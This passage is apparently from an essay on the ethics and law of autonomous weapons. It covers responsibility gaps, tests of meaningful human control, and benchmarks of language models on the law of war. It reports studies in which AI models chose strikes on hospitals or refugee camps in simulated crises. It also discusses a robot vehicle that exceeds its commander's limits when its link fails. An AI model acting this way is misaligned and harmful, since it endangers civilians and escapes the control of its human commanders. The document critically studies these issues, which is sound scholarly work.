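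Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, point out that for a conviction, international criminal law also requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Commanders, programmers and the officials who reviewed the weapon could each say, perhaps truthfully, that they played only a limited part or that nobody could have predicted its behaviour. All of them might then be innocent of an act that would have been a war crime if a soldier had chosen to commit it. Miller also distinguishes a legal responsibility gap from the moral one, which he doubts exists.

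Under the military law doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not work if the weapon is treated as the subordinate, because it presupposes that the subordinate has committed a crime, which a machine without intentions cannot do. Punishing a machine would also make no sense. The duty to prevent harm is more useful, because a commander who keeps launching a weapon after it has struck an ambulance can no longer claim that another such strike was unexpected.

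Miller's main proposal is that people can hold responsibility jointly. In his account, people act jointly when each intentionally does their part, believing that together they will achieve a shared end, which each has only because the others have it too. He gives the example of a soldier who reports a man digging and apparently planting a bomb. A drone crew studies close-up video and correctly concludes that the man is planting one, the commander gives the order and an operator fires. The operator relies on the analysts' judgement, and the analysts give it knowing that the operator will act on it. Each person is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the man's death, even though many people took part.

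Software that does the analysts' work does not join the group, because it has no intentions and cannot share the group's end. The responsibility stays with the people around it. Miller adds that armed forces can create new responsibilities by redesigning people's roles. An air force could, for example, make a named officer answerable for every change to a weapon's library of targets. If the library later turned out to include a civilian weather radar, it would have been that officer's job to prevent it. Where many people jointly caused a disaster, Miller would also consider criminal liability for the unit, with heavier punishment for commanders than for their subordinates.

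This is a better answer to Sparrow than picking a single culprit, because it fits how armed forces carry out attacks. But it works best for people who know what the others are doing. An engineer who trained an image classifier for a different customer three years ago hardly shares a goal with the crew that fires the missile. Creating a new role also does not give its holder the power to perform it. If nobody can predict how a weapon will behave after an update, making one officer responsible for the update is as unfair as Sparrow feared.

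Simpson and Müller (2016) reject Sparrow's premise in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, arguing that respect for the enemy does not require individual responsibility for every person killed in war. They think the crucial question is whether the weapons redistribute the risks of war fairly. Sparrow later wrote in *Robots and respect* that the strongest argument from respect depends on regarding the robot as the killer rather than as something a person uses to kill.

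Some philosophers accept the premise but suggest that a sufficiently senior person could sign a "blank cheque", taking responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons do. This would be less unfair to that person because they agreed to it. But volunteering to take the blame doesn't make someone deserve it, and the victims' families might see the arrangement as a formality.

### The moral crumple zone

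Sparrow worried about officers who give orders, while the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about whoever is closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for cases in which people attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to an introduction to Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography. This can happen by accident or on purpose.

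Elish developed the idea by studying accidents and the press coverage of them. One was the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft, which fell into the Atlantic. The pilots made serious mistakes, but blaming only them leaves out the designers of a system that did almost all the flying and then returned control to the crew in an emergency.

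A responsibility gap occurs when there is nobody to blame, and a moral crumple zone when the wrong person is blamed. Both can arise because the person with the authority to stop a machine lacks the knowledge or time to do so. Investigators determined to find someone responsible may then blame the operator.

A rule that somebody must always be responsible is therefore not enough. An army could comply with it by giving a corporal a screen, a stop button and three seconds to press it. In the hardest case Miller considers, a weapon has to engage an attacker near civilians faster than its operator can make an informed judgement. He avoids this mistake by holding the commanders who chose to deploy the weapon responsible for the outcome. Anyone applying a good test of meaningful control should likewise establish what each person can actually know and do before deciding what they must answer for.

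### Tests of meaningful control

Article 36's original 2013 test had three parts, which Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, label information, action and accountability. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and the reasons for proposing any specific object as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action, though a single attack could include several targets. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

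In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics unrelated to the ICRC, asked for much more. It wanted the commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and to be able to react to any changes since the attack was planned. The commander would also need to take an active part in the attack, have time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

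Horowitz and Scharre objected that these standards would outlaw weapons as old as the sling. Nobody who used a catapult could see everything around the target or call back the stone. They looked instead at how soldiers, pilots and sailors use weapons that most people accept, and concluded that meaningful human control has three essential elements:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
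2. Operators have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Developers design and test the weapon, and armed forces train its operators, so as to ensure effective control over its use.

By this standard, the button-presser in Article 36's example does not have meaningful control. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range does, even though all the pilot's information comes from sensors and computers. So does a crew that launches a "fire and forget" missile, which they cannot recall, as long as they understand how it works and where it is unreliable.

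Horowitz and Scharre's method favours existing weapons. They consider a definition impractical if it rules out weapons that armed forces now use without controversy, so a definition that passes their test could never show that accepting one of those weapons had been a mistake. The comparison with the catapult is also weaker than it looks, because little can change in the seconds before a stone lands. Being able to call off an attack matters more when a weapon spends hours looking for a target.

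Roff and Moyes (2016) paid more attention to what happens after launch. They listed four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context; timely human action and the capacity to intervene in time; and accountability to a certain standard. They acknowledged that it may be hard to specify in detail how much control is appropriate for each use of a weapon.

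### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their test for meaningful control on Fischer and Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, which Schwarz also uses. In that account, people control an action if the process behind it is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from one person's mind to a whole system of people and machines, and propose two necessary conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The *tracing* condition requires that what the system does must always be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who is in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may hold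 them responsible for what it does.

The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that people know something only if their belief would change with the facts. A system tracks whether children are present at a target if it would detect them when they were there and would not report any when they were absent. It then has to act on that information as its users' moral reasons require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow people to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, rather than demanding perfection.

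A good record does not prove that a system is tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies without fail but was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves in its training pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

They also tell a story from the Falklands War in which a British ship's Goalkeeper gun classified an incoming Argentine Exocet as friendly because Britain's French allies used the same type of missile. The details are doubtful, since the Royal Navy fitted Goalkeeper only after the war, but the mistake is plausible. An enemy may use the same type of missile as an ally, so the type alone doesn't show that a missile is friendly.

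Drunk driving is the usual example of tracing. Drivers may be too drunk to steer when they hit someone, but they are responsible because they chose to drink while sober. Similarly, an officer who cannot influence a weapon in flight may be responsible for having launched it. If the manufacturer concealed a defect, the responsibility traces back to the manufacturer instead.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system may track the reasons of a designer or a legislator rather than those of its operator, so in principle a weapon that nobody is supervising could still be under meaningful human control. They also point out that such control does not make a weapon good, because a system can faithfully carry out wicked plans.

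### Three roles and five levels

Writing for ICRAC five years after its original statement, Amoroso and Tamburrini gave up the search for a single standard. They thought that strict formulas would condemn defensive weapons such as the Phalanx for no good reason, while permissive ones would allow attacks on targets that nobody had considered. They asked instead what the human is there to do, and identified three roles:

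- to act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not lead to an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them;
- to secure accountability if the weapon breaks the law;
- to ensure that a moral agent, rather than a machine, takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

They then apply these roles through graded rules, using Sharkey's five levels of control. The default is level 1 or 2, at which a person chooses the target. States could agree on exceptions based on the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works. Level 3, at which a person approves the machine's choice, may be enough for targets that planners have already selected, or where a person confirms that no civilians are present. Level 4, at which a person can only veto an attack, may be enough for a weapon that defends an occupied site or vehicle against incoming missiles. Loitering, swarming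 and learned decision-making make a weapon less predictable, so it needs more human control.

Amoroso and Tamburrini originally ruled out level 5, at which nobody intervenes after activation. They have since allowed that limits on time and space could be so tight that a person would in effect have chosen the target.

Miller also wants to prohibit weapons that nobody can override, but he would permit some on-the-loop weapons. The easiest case is when people have enough time and information to judge each target. He thinks a weapon might also be acceptable against a large wave of attackers, if someone can decide whether to start or stop the defence as a whole. He is more hesitant about using one against a single attacker that only a machine could stop and that would otherwise kill a very large number of civilians. He finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override,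 but Sparrow had already given one reason in 2007: the communication link is an obvious target for the enemy.

### A two-hour search for radars

These tests can give very different results for the same attack. Suppose an officer launches an anti-radar loitering munition like the Harpy into an area measuring ten kilometres by ten. For two hours it will dive on any emitter that matches its library. It has no data link, so nobody can call it back. Intelligence officers have reported a mobile enemy radar in the area, and photographs from that morning show farmland, a few roads and a village with a clinic. After eighty minutes, an enemy crew parks a radar truck beside the clinic and switches the radar on. The munition destroys the truck and kills several patients.

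The radar was a lawful target, but an officer who knew where it was would have had to weigh its military value against the danger to the patients, and might have waited for it to move. This officer could not know its location. The photographs were a poor guide to where a radar would be an hour later, because a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can cross the whole square in fifteen minutes.

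The table gives the likely verdict on this attack and on two variations. In one, the officer launches the munition over an empty desert. In the other, the munition still searches the farmland but has a camera and a data link that let an operator call off its dive.

| Test | Farmland, no link | Empty desert, no link | Farmland, with an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably passes |
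| ICRAC, 2014 | Fails | Fails | Doubtful |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Probably passes | Passes | Passes |
| Roff and Moyes | Probably fails | Doubtful | Probably passes |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes tracing, fails tracking | Probably passes both | Passes if the operator can judge in time |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails | Fails | Fails if the operator has only a veto |
| Miller | Fails | Fails | Passes if the operator can judge in time |

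Horowitz and Scharre are the most lenient because they judge the attack by what the officer knew at launch. If the officer understood that the munition cannot detect buildings, and had good reason to expect the radar to stay away from the village, what the enemy did eighty minutes later does not change their verdict. Their verdict would change if the officer had known that this enemy regularly parks radars beside clinics. But their standard of "sufficient information" does not limit the time or area of an attack, so two careful lawyers could disagree about whether two hours was too long.

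Under Article 36's test, the officer took a positive action, and the munition can make only one attack. The requirement for information about specific targets is harder to meet. Nobody could consider why this emitter was a target, because nobody knew that the munition would select it.

The tests proposed by ICRAC and by Roff and Moyes apply to the whole flight. A munition that nobody can recall clearly fails ICRAC's requirement for a way to abort the attack. Roff and Moyes might accept it over the desert if they treated the whole search as one attack and the launch as its timely human action. Over farmland, the officer's information about the context would go out of date too quickly.

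The attack passes the tracing condition in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's test because the officer understood the weapon and chose to launch it. It fails the tracking condition because the clinic's presence, which would have been a reason for the officer to hold fire, could not change what the munition did. Like the classifier that detected snow, the munition responds to something that often accompanies what its users care about, in this case radar emissions. It would also attack an ally using a captured radar that matched its library. Emissions may be a good enough guide in an empty desert, where there are no civilians to harm.

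The officer is therefore answerable for the deaths even though the attack was not under meaningful control. Sparrow's critics can use this to show that a weapon can lack meaningful control without leaving a responsibility gap. But it also means that a government does not show that it controls a weapon by naming an officer who will answer for it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini judge the attack by the operator's role, and here the operator has none after launch. In *Filling the Empty Box*, they object that the state then has a duty of care towards civilians that it cannot fulfil, because none of its agents can influence what happens next. They would make an exception for a weapon under severe limits, but two hours and 100 square kilometres are far looser than that. Even over the desert, they want a person to confirm that no civilians are present.

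The data link is an improvement if the operator sees the clinic in time to stop the attack. If the picture arrives two seconds before impact, the link mainly creates a moral crumple zone. The operator appears to have allowed the attack, while the officer who chose the area and length of the search can point out that somebody was supervising.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven best explain what went wrong at the clinic, but they leave governments to decide how reliably a weapon must track the relevant facts. Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels are easier to write into a treaty, because officials can check before an attack whether an operator has to approve it, but their rules would forbid some attacks that endanger no civilians. Horowitz and Scharre's elements would be the easiest for armed forces to accept, largely because they require little change.

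### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the Australian researchers Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the idea of control. They argue that direct supervision sacrifices the speed that armed forces want from autonomous systems, and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. They would treat machines more like subordinates under "mission command", a practice with roots in the Prussian army. The commander explains the purpose of a mission, sets limits and decides how much risk to accept, and subordinates work out how to achieve that purpose. S. Kate Devitt had introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a related idea, in which commanders write instructions in advance, as patients do for their future medical care.

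Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional robot vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The vehicle proposes three routes, and the commander chooses one that offers some concealment without taking too long. The commander also orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle requests guidance, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander finds out partway through, notes that the vehicle has exceeded its risk threshold to serve the wider mission, and approves. The soldier reaches the hospital, and Hepworth and colleagues present the episode as a success for mission command.

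It is a much less reassuring precedent for weapons. Suppose the officer in the earlier example had instructed the munition to destroy the radar but to request approval before attacking anything near the village. If the enemy jammed the link and the munition attacked anyway because it rated the radar as important enough, the officer's approval afterwards would not help the patients.

Hepworth and colleagues refer to a "perceived" accountability gap. They argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon, so a chain of responsibility is always present, and they place accountability with the military unit as a whole. But Sparrow asked whether it would be fair to hold any of the people in that chain responsible, and showing that the chain exists doesn't answer him. Miller also considers holding units liable, but only because their members were jointly at fault. Without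 some account of who did what wrong, moving accountability to the unit doesn't close the gap.

Hepworth and colleagues also make two concessions that strengthen this objection. They accept that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, does not extend to machines. They also aim to shape a machine's decisions through constraints and preferences rather than predict everything it will do, which they say may be impossible. Commanders can give human subordinates freedom partly because subordinates have to answer for how they use it. An officer who exceeds an order may have to justify the decision to a court martial. A machine would have the same freedom without having to answer for anything, which is what troubled Sparrow about child soldiers.

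Clear limits and reporting rules would still be useful, because investigators could find out who set the 5 per cent limit and why. But if the software can never exceed its limits, the commander is exercising control in advance, which Horowitz and Scharre's definition already allows. If the software can exceed them whenever it calculates that the mission requires it, Hepworth and colleagues still need to explain who is responsible when that calculation is wrong.

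## Whether judgement and care can be delegated

Software that is allowed to exceed its orders when a mission requires it must first judge whether the mission does. Critics object to delegating this kind of judgement for two reasons, which people often confuse. One is that machines judge too poorly to be relied on in an attack. The other is that machines should not make such judgements even if they could make them well. The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns separated the two in his 2017 paper *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* as "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" Better engineering might settle the first question but not the second.

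### What the law requires of an attacker

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, published by the ICRC as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Under the principle of distinction, attackers must tell combatants from civilians and may direct their operations only against military objectives. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must assume so. They also must not attack combatants who clearly express an intention to surrender, or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, as long as those combatants commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. This protection covers anyone the attacker should have recognised as out of the fight, even if the attacker did not.

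The proportionality rule prohibits an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The protocol gives no formula for comparing the two, so somebody has to weigh them for each attack.

The duty of constant care applies throughout an operation, and Article 57 adds specific precautions for attacks. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. An attack must stop if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive. These duties apply to every kind of weapon. According to CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a legal guide from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, they are also part of customary law, so they do not depend on a state having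 ratified the protocol.

Article 57 does not specify to whom a mistake must become apparent. In 1977 that could only have been a person. An autonomous weapon's camera might record a man raising his hands while nobody is watching.

### A fighter beside a clinic

Suppose an armed quadcopter is searching a village for enemy fighters and finds a man in uniform behind a low wall next to a clinic. He was firing at a patrol a minute ago, but his rifle now lies on the ground a metre away. He has one hand in the air and is holding his other arm against his side.

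The man was a lawful target while he was firing. Whether he still is depends largely on why he raised his hand. He may be surrendering with one hand because his other arm is broken, signalling to someone behind him, or trying to trick his attackers. The protocol prohibits feigning surrender in order to kill, but attackers are not allowed to assume that everyone who raises a hand is feigning. If he starts crawling towards the clinic, somebody also has to judge whether he is escaping or looking for a doctor.

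The clinic keeps its protection even though a fighter took cover beside it, and would keep it even if some of the patients were wounded soldiers. If someone had fired from inside, the attacker would still have to give a warning before treating the clinic as a target.

If the man is still fighting, the attacker has to consider proportionality. A single bullet might endanger nobody else, while a grenade could injure patients through a window. Stopping one rifleman brings little advantage if the patrol has reached cover, but much more if he is about to hit someone in the patrol.

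Taking care here mostly means reducing the doubt. The quadcopter could wait, move to see the other arm, or order the man through a loudspeaker to step away from the rifle. A soldier who tried any of this might get shot. Sending a quadcopter instead puts only the machine at risk, which is one of the best arguments for using one.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a defence of autonomous weapons, argues that critics exaggerate what the law requires. Fighters who want to surrender have to express it clearly, so attackers need only recognise signs such as raised hands or a white flag. The article says that software can recognise such patterns reliably and that some existing weapons already do. It also cites the Rendulic rule, from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, under which courts judge soldiers by the information reasonably available to them at the time.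 For example, an infantryman clearing a trench may have to notice a wounded enemy whom a fast-jet pilot could not have seen.

This is a good answer for a man who drops his rifle and raises both hands, but it is less useful for the man beside the clinic, whose injury may prevent him from making that gesture. The Rendulic rule can also count against a weapon's users as well as excuse them. A quadcopter hovering ten metres away has roughly the infantryman's view, and the more a weapon's sensors can detect, the less excuse its users have for missing something.

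The article also attributes the whole attack to the people who deploy the weapon, much as the ICRC does. If they are the only ones acting, nobody can suspend the attack after launch, which is when this man raised his hand. Sari's objection about verifying targets therefore applies to surrender too. The objection matters a great deal for a weapon that searches for hours, though little for a missile that lands within seconds.

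### How well AI models judge

A Harpy cannot make any of these judgements. Current AI models might, and several groups tested them in 2025 and 2026.

In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 language models 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. Average scores ranged from 81 to 95 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. The models were weakest on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. One sample question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians for a "significant" advantage. The correct answer is that it may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without deciding whether 15 deaths are excessive, which is the part an officer would find difficult. The scores are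 therefore much stronger evidence that models know the rules than that they can apply them.

Models also usually refuse openly criminal requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts designed to elicit violations, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts, and the best refused more than 98 per cent.

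Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, does not consider refusals a sufficient test, because few real decisions are labelled as crimes. He ran 90 simulated crises, each with a single model playing all six countries. In each of 14 turns, each country chose three actions from a list of 30 that ranged from diplomacy to strikes on a hospital or a refugee camp. At least one country attacked a civilian target in two-thirds of the runs with LLaMA 3.1, about a third with GPT-4o and a sixth with Gemini 2.5.

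Those percentages should be read in light of the fact that each run allowed up to 252 choices. LLaMA 3.1 averaged about three and a half civilian strikes per run and Gemini 2.5 just under one. Still, an officer who chose to bomb a refugee camp once in 252 decisions would be a war criminal. The expected civilian casualties per strike on civilian or dual-use targets also rose, from 16.5 in the early turns of the crises to 27.7 in the late ones.

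Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding of these tests, *WARBENCH*. They wrote 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to draft a plan of action for each. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law 92 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied 31 to 38.5 per cent of the time. Compressing one of these to run on weaker hardware reduced its compliance rate from 31 to 7.5 per cent.

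Li and colleagues attribute most violations to models failing to identify that a legal limit applied. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Asking models to reason explicitly before answering raised compliance slightly, by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points.

Conflicting evidence impaired planning more than missing evidence did. When Li and colleagues removed 40 per cent of the information in the scenarios, Claude's score for the tactical quality of its plans fell from 0.84 to 0.74. When they replaced the same share with contradictory reports, it fell to 0.48. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction. The score measures tactics rather than legality, but the man beside the clinic presents the same kind of problem, because his uniform and recent shots suggest he is a lawful target, while the rifle on the ground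 suggests he may not be.

The numbers warrant caution because the three models that marked the test were also among the nine that took it. They also used checklists written by military lawyers, who had already broken down principles such as proportionality into specific items, so some of the legal judgement came from the lawyers. In a check on 27 scenarios, models agreed with human experts 89 per cent of the time with the checklists and 71 per cent without them.

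These results weaken the general claim that no machine could apply the law of war. The best models handle most written cases correctly, developers have since released stronger ones, and many of the failures look like faults that better training could reduce. But the results provide little support for any particular weapon. The model can read in a written scenario that there is a clinic, whereas a weapon has to identify the clinic using its sensors. The best models also run in data centres, and a munition that has lost its data link has to use a model small enough to run on board.

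Heyns argues that machines should be compared with people in the same situation, who also make many mistakes. He imagines a kind of Turing test in which experts try to tell from the results of attacks whether a person or a machine chose the targets. The tests so far compare models with one another or with experts' answers, so they can't show whether officers under fire would have done better.

### Machines without fear or anger

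The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines could eventually do better than soldiers. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them. He argues that robots need not be perfect, only better than soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge. Designers can leave those emotions out of a robot, and because it doesn't need to protect itself, it can wait for confirmation of a target before firing.

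Heyns accepts much of this and calls human compliance with the law "appallingly low". A 2018 study by Larry Lewis found that misidentification accounted for close to half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. This supports Arkin if machines can identify people better than soldiers do. It also suggests that removing anger would solve only part of the problem, since a calm observer can also mistake a farmer for a fighter.

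*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* extends the argument with a hypothetical attack on a command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians work inside, and the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A precision bomb would kill everyone in the building. An autonomous drone would recognise the soldiers by their combat dress and shoot them, but it would probably also kill three to five civilians by mistaking mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The article concludes that the attacker would be *obliged* to use the drone, because the law requires feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm.

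If those were the only two options, it would be hard to disagree, because the cleaner with the mop is no better off under the bomb. But the same duty would require the attacker to consider a drone whose operator approves each shot, or one that does not fire at people in civilian clothes. The example shows that an inaccurate autonomous weapon can be better than a bomb, but not that the weapon needs to be autonomous.

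### The argument from dignity

Heyns would prohibit the use of fully autonomous weapons against people even if they saved many lives, because he thinks people have a right to dignity as well as to life. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) quotes his explanation that the victim has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". The man beside the clinic can hope that a soldier will see how frightened he is and wait, but he has no such hope with a machine that compares his outline with a stored profile, even if the machine happens to spare him.

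The philosopher Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion by considering the attacker's duties. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), he argued that people must not delegate to a machine the authority to start using lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is legitimate in that case.

Heyns is concerned with weapons that attack people, so his argument gives little reason to object to a Phalanx shooting down a missile. He also accepts autonomous functions that remain under meaningful human control.

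A common objection to the dignity argument is that soldiers under artillery fire can't appeal to anyone's humanity either. Renic and Schwarz reply that the wrong lies in how the attacker selects the target, regardless of what the explosion does to the victim. But gunners who shell a wooded hill haven't considered the people on it individually. They have chosen the hill, but Wood's commander similarly chooses the area an anti-tank weapon may search. The dignity argument is therefore most persuasive against weapons that select individual people by profile, especially where many of the people nearby are civilians.

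A more serious problem with the dignity argument is that acting on it could lead to more civilian deaths. If machines killed half as many civilians as soldiers did, a ban would sacrifice people who might gladly have given up the chance to appeal to a soldier's mercy. Heyns accepts that consequence. Someone who doesn't could still treat dignity as a reason against these weapons, but one that saving enough lives would outweigh.

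### Judgement as a human skill

Another argument is based on the wording of the laws of war. Terms such as "excessive" and "feasible" have no fixed values, so people have to work out what they require in each situation. Asaro therefore thinks that these laws presuppose human interpreters, much as a trial presupposes a judge. Suchman made a related point about soldiers who follow rules in situations that the rules' writers did not foresee.

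This could be a prediction that no program will match a competent officer in such cases. Li and colleagues' results count against that prediction, though not conclusively. It could also mean that a judgement requires somebody who takes responsibility for it, gives reasons and accepts criticism. No test score could refute that, because a model that got every scenario right would still not be answerable for its decisions. But then the argument is about who ought to judge, not what machines can do, so its supporters should not present a machine's errors as proof of it.

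The philosopher Shannon Vallor is more concerned with the effect on soldiers. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), Vallor argues that moral judgement is a skill people acquire as Aristotle thought they acquired virtues, by repeatedly making real decisions and learning from them. A cadet can learn the rule on surrender in an afternoon, but needs experience to judge whether a frightened man with one hand up is really surrendering. If machines make these decisions, soldiers may lose the skill or never develop it, which Vallor calls moral deskilling.

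Crogan worried about a similar loss, but Vallor's version better explains why it would matter even to an army with excellent machines. Today's lieutenants will become the generals who decide where to send the weapons and what limits to set. If they have never had to judge a doubtful surrender, they may not think of the ways one can go wrong.

However, combat also teaches bad habits. A soldier who has lost friends to a feigned surrender may become worse at recognising a real one. Whether practice improves moral judgement probably depends on training, leadership and what happens to soldiers who behave badly. Vallor's argument is philosophical and does not rest on findings about particular units. Armies might preserve some of the skill through exercises, as airlines do by making pilots practise emergencies in simulators.

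### Cold killing

Renic and Schwarz think Arkin's view of atrocity is too narrow. Soldiers have murdered civilians in a rage, but some of the worst killing in history was calm and organised. They describe how British commanders in the Boer War measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded, and how the American military in Vietnam used body counts, which rewarded units for killing. Troops there came to regard anyone in loose black clothes as a potential enemy. They also discuss the Nazi camps, though they deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide.

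Renic and Schwarz use the psychologist Herbert Kelman's 1973 account of three processes that weaken moral restraint to explain how ordinary people take part in systematic killing. Authorisation lets people leave the moral question to a superior. Routinisation divides the work into small tasks, so that nobody has to think about the whole. Dehumanisation excludes the victims from the group to whom moral rules apply. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen all three, because operators defer to a system that seems more competent than they are, perform one narrow task within it, and see its targets as data.

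They find signs of this in the American drone programme, where one intelligence source said analysts stopped using the names of the people they were tracking. Barack Obama later said the machinery had become "too easy" and that he had to remind those involved that "this isn't target practice".

This history is good evidence that removing anger would not end atrocities. It is weaker evidence that autonomous weapons would make them worse. People carried out all of these killings despite their capacity for mercy, and a policy of rewarding body counts would have been brutal with any weapon.

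The history is more relevant when commanders define the enemy too broadly. At My Lai in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American troops and the villagers they were killing, and threatened to have his crew open fire on the troops. A weapon given the target profile "anyone in black clothes" would apply it without exception. Arkin's governor would not help if it used the same profile to decide who was a combatant. But Arkin could reply that a written profile is easier to inspect than an unofficial attitude among soldiers, and that a lawyer could reject this one before the weapon was deployed.

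Renic and Schwarz conclude that soldiers often fail to show restraint but that machines lack "the very capacity" for it. This is partly a claim about what machines can do, so it depends on the technology more than Renic and Schwarz acknowledge.

### What care adds to accuracy

Care requires concern for the people a weapon misjudges, even if they are few enough that its accuracy across many attacks is high. Suppose that two in every hundred fighters a weapon encounters are trying to surrender. If the weapon cannot recognise surrender, it will misjudge those two but still be right about the other 98, and its makers can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 98 per cent.

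Even the legal duty, which is narrower than care in Stiegler's sense, involves more than a low error rate. Someone who takes care pays attention to the particular person in front of them. For the man beside the clinic, that means noticing the arm he is not raising and trying to find out why. Software can do some of this, since designers could make a weapon recheck its data or alert an operator whenever the evidence conflicts. The models Li and colleagues tested tended to settle on one version of events instead, but developers may be able to correct that.

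Care also includes being ready to hold back. Designers can set a weapon to fire only when its target is almost certainly lawful, and Arkin is right that a machine can wait longer than a soldier can. But the threshold depends on how much doubt the weapon's users will tolerate, and a losing army could lower it for every weapon at once. The threshold also deals only with doubt, whereas a soldier who spares an enemy he catches washing knows that the law allows him to shoot. A designer could add an exception for people who are washing, but an army would probably have little reason to buy a weapon that spares lawful targets.

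People cannot delegate answering for an attack afterwards. If an autonomous weapon kills a man after he raises his hand, it can provide a better record than a soldier's memory, and investigators could use it to see what the camera recorded when he did so. Somebody still has to explain the death to his family and decide whether to change the weapon's settings. The problem of the responsibility gap is whether it is fair to hold that person responsible, but even an officer who willingly accepts responsibility may not have much to tell the family. The officer can describe the target profile and its error rate, which explain why the weapon fires at men like the one it killed. A bomber pilot often could not say much more. A soldier who had watched the man for ten seconds could at least tell the family what he seemed to be doing and why it did not look like surrender.

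## How much time a human supervisor has

The supervisor of an automated weapon may have less than ten seconds to act. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people can lose control of a machine simply because they are slower than it is. He gave the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react. People might understand what a fast machine had done only when it was too late to prevent it.

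A stop button does not solve this problem by itself, because people also need to know when to press it. Wiener compared people without that knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, who fall over despite healthy muscles because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. He worried about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody has the data to intervene before it is over. He gave no figures for how much time people would have, but for a weapon they are easy to work out.

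### The decision window

The decision window is the time a person has to judge whether to act. For an incoming missile, it is:

*decision window = time to impact − (detection + processing + communication)*

Detection is the time the sensors need to confirm that something is there. Processing is the time the software needs to work out what it is and where it is going. Communication is the time needed to alert the operator and to send the operator's order to the weapon.

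If a ship's radar first picks up an incoming missile 30 kilometres away, and the missile flies at 1,000 metres a second, it will hit the ship in 30 seconds. If detection takes three seconds, processing four and communication three, the operator has 20 seconds left. But the ship's interceptor also needs time to reach the missile. If the interceptor is equally fast and the crew want to destroy the missile at least five kilometres away, they must fire while it is still ten kilometres away, which leaves the operator only ten seconds.

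These subtractions stay the same however far away the radar first sees the missile, so the range makes a large difference:

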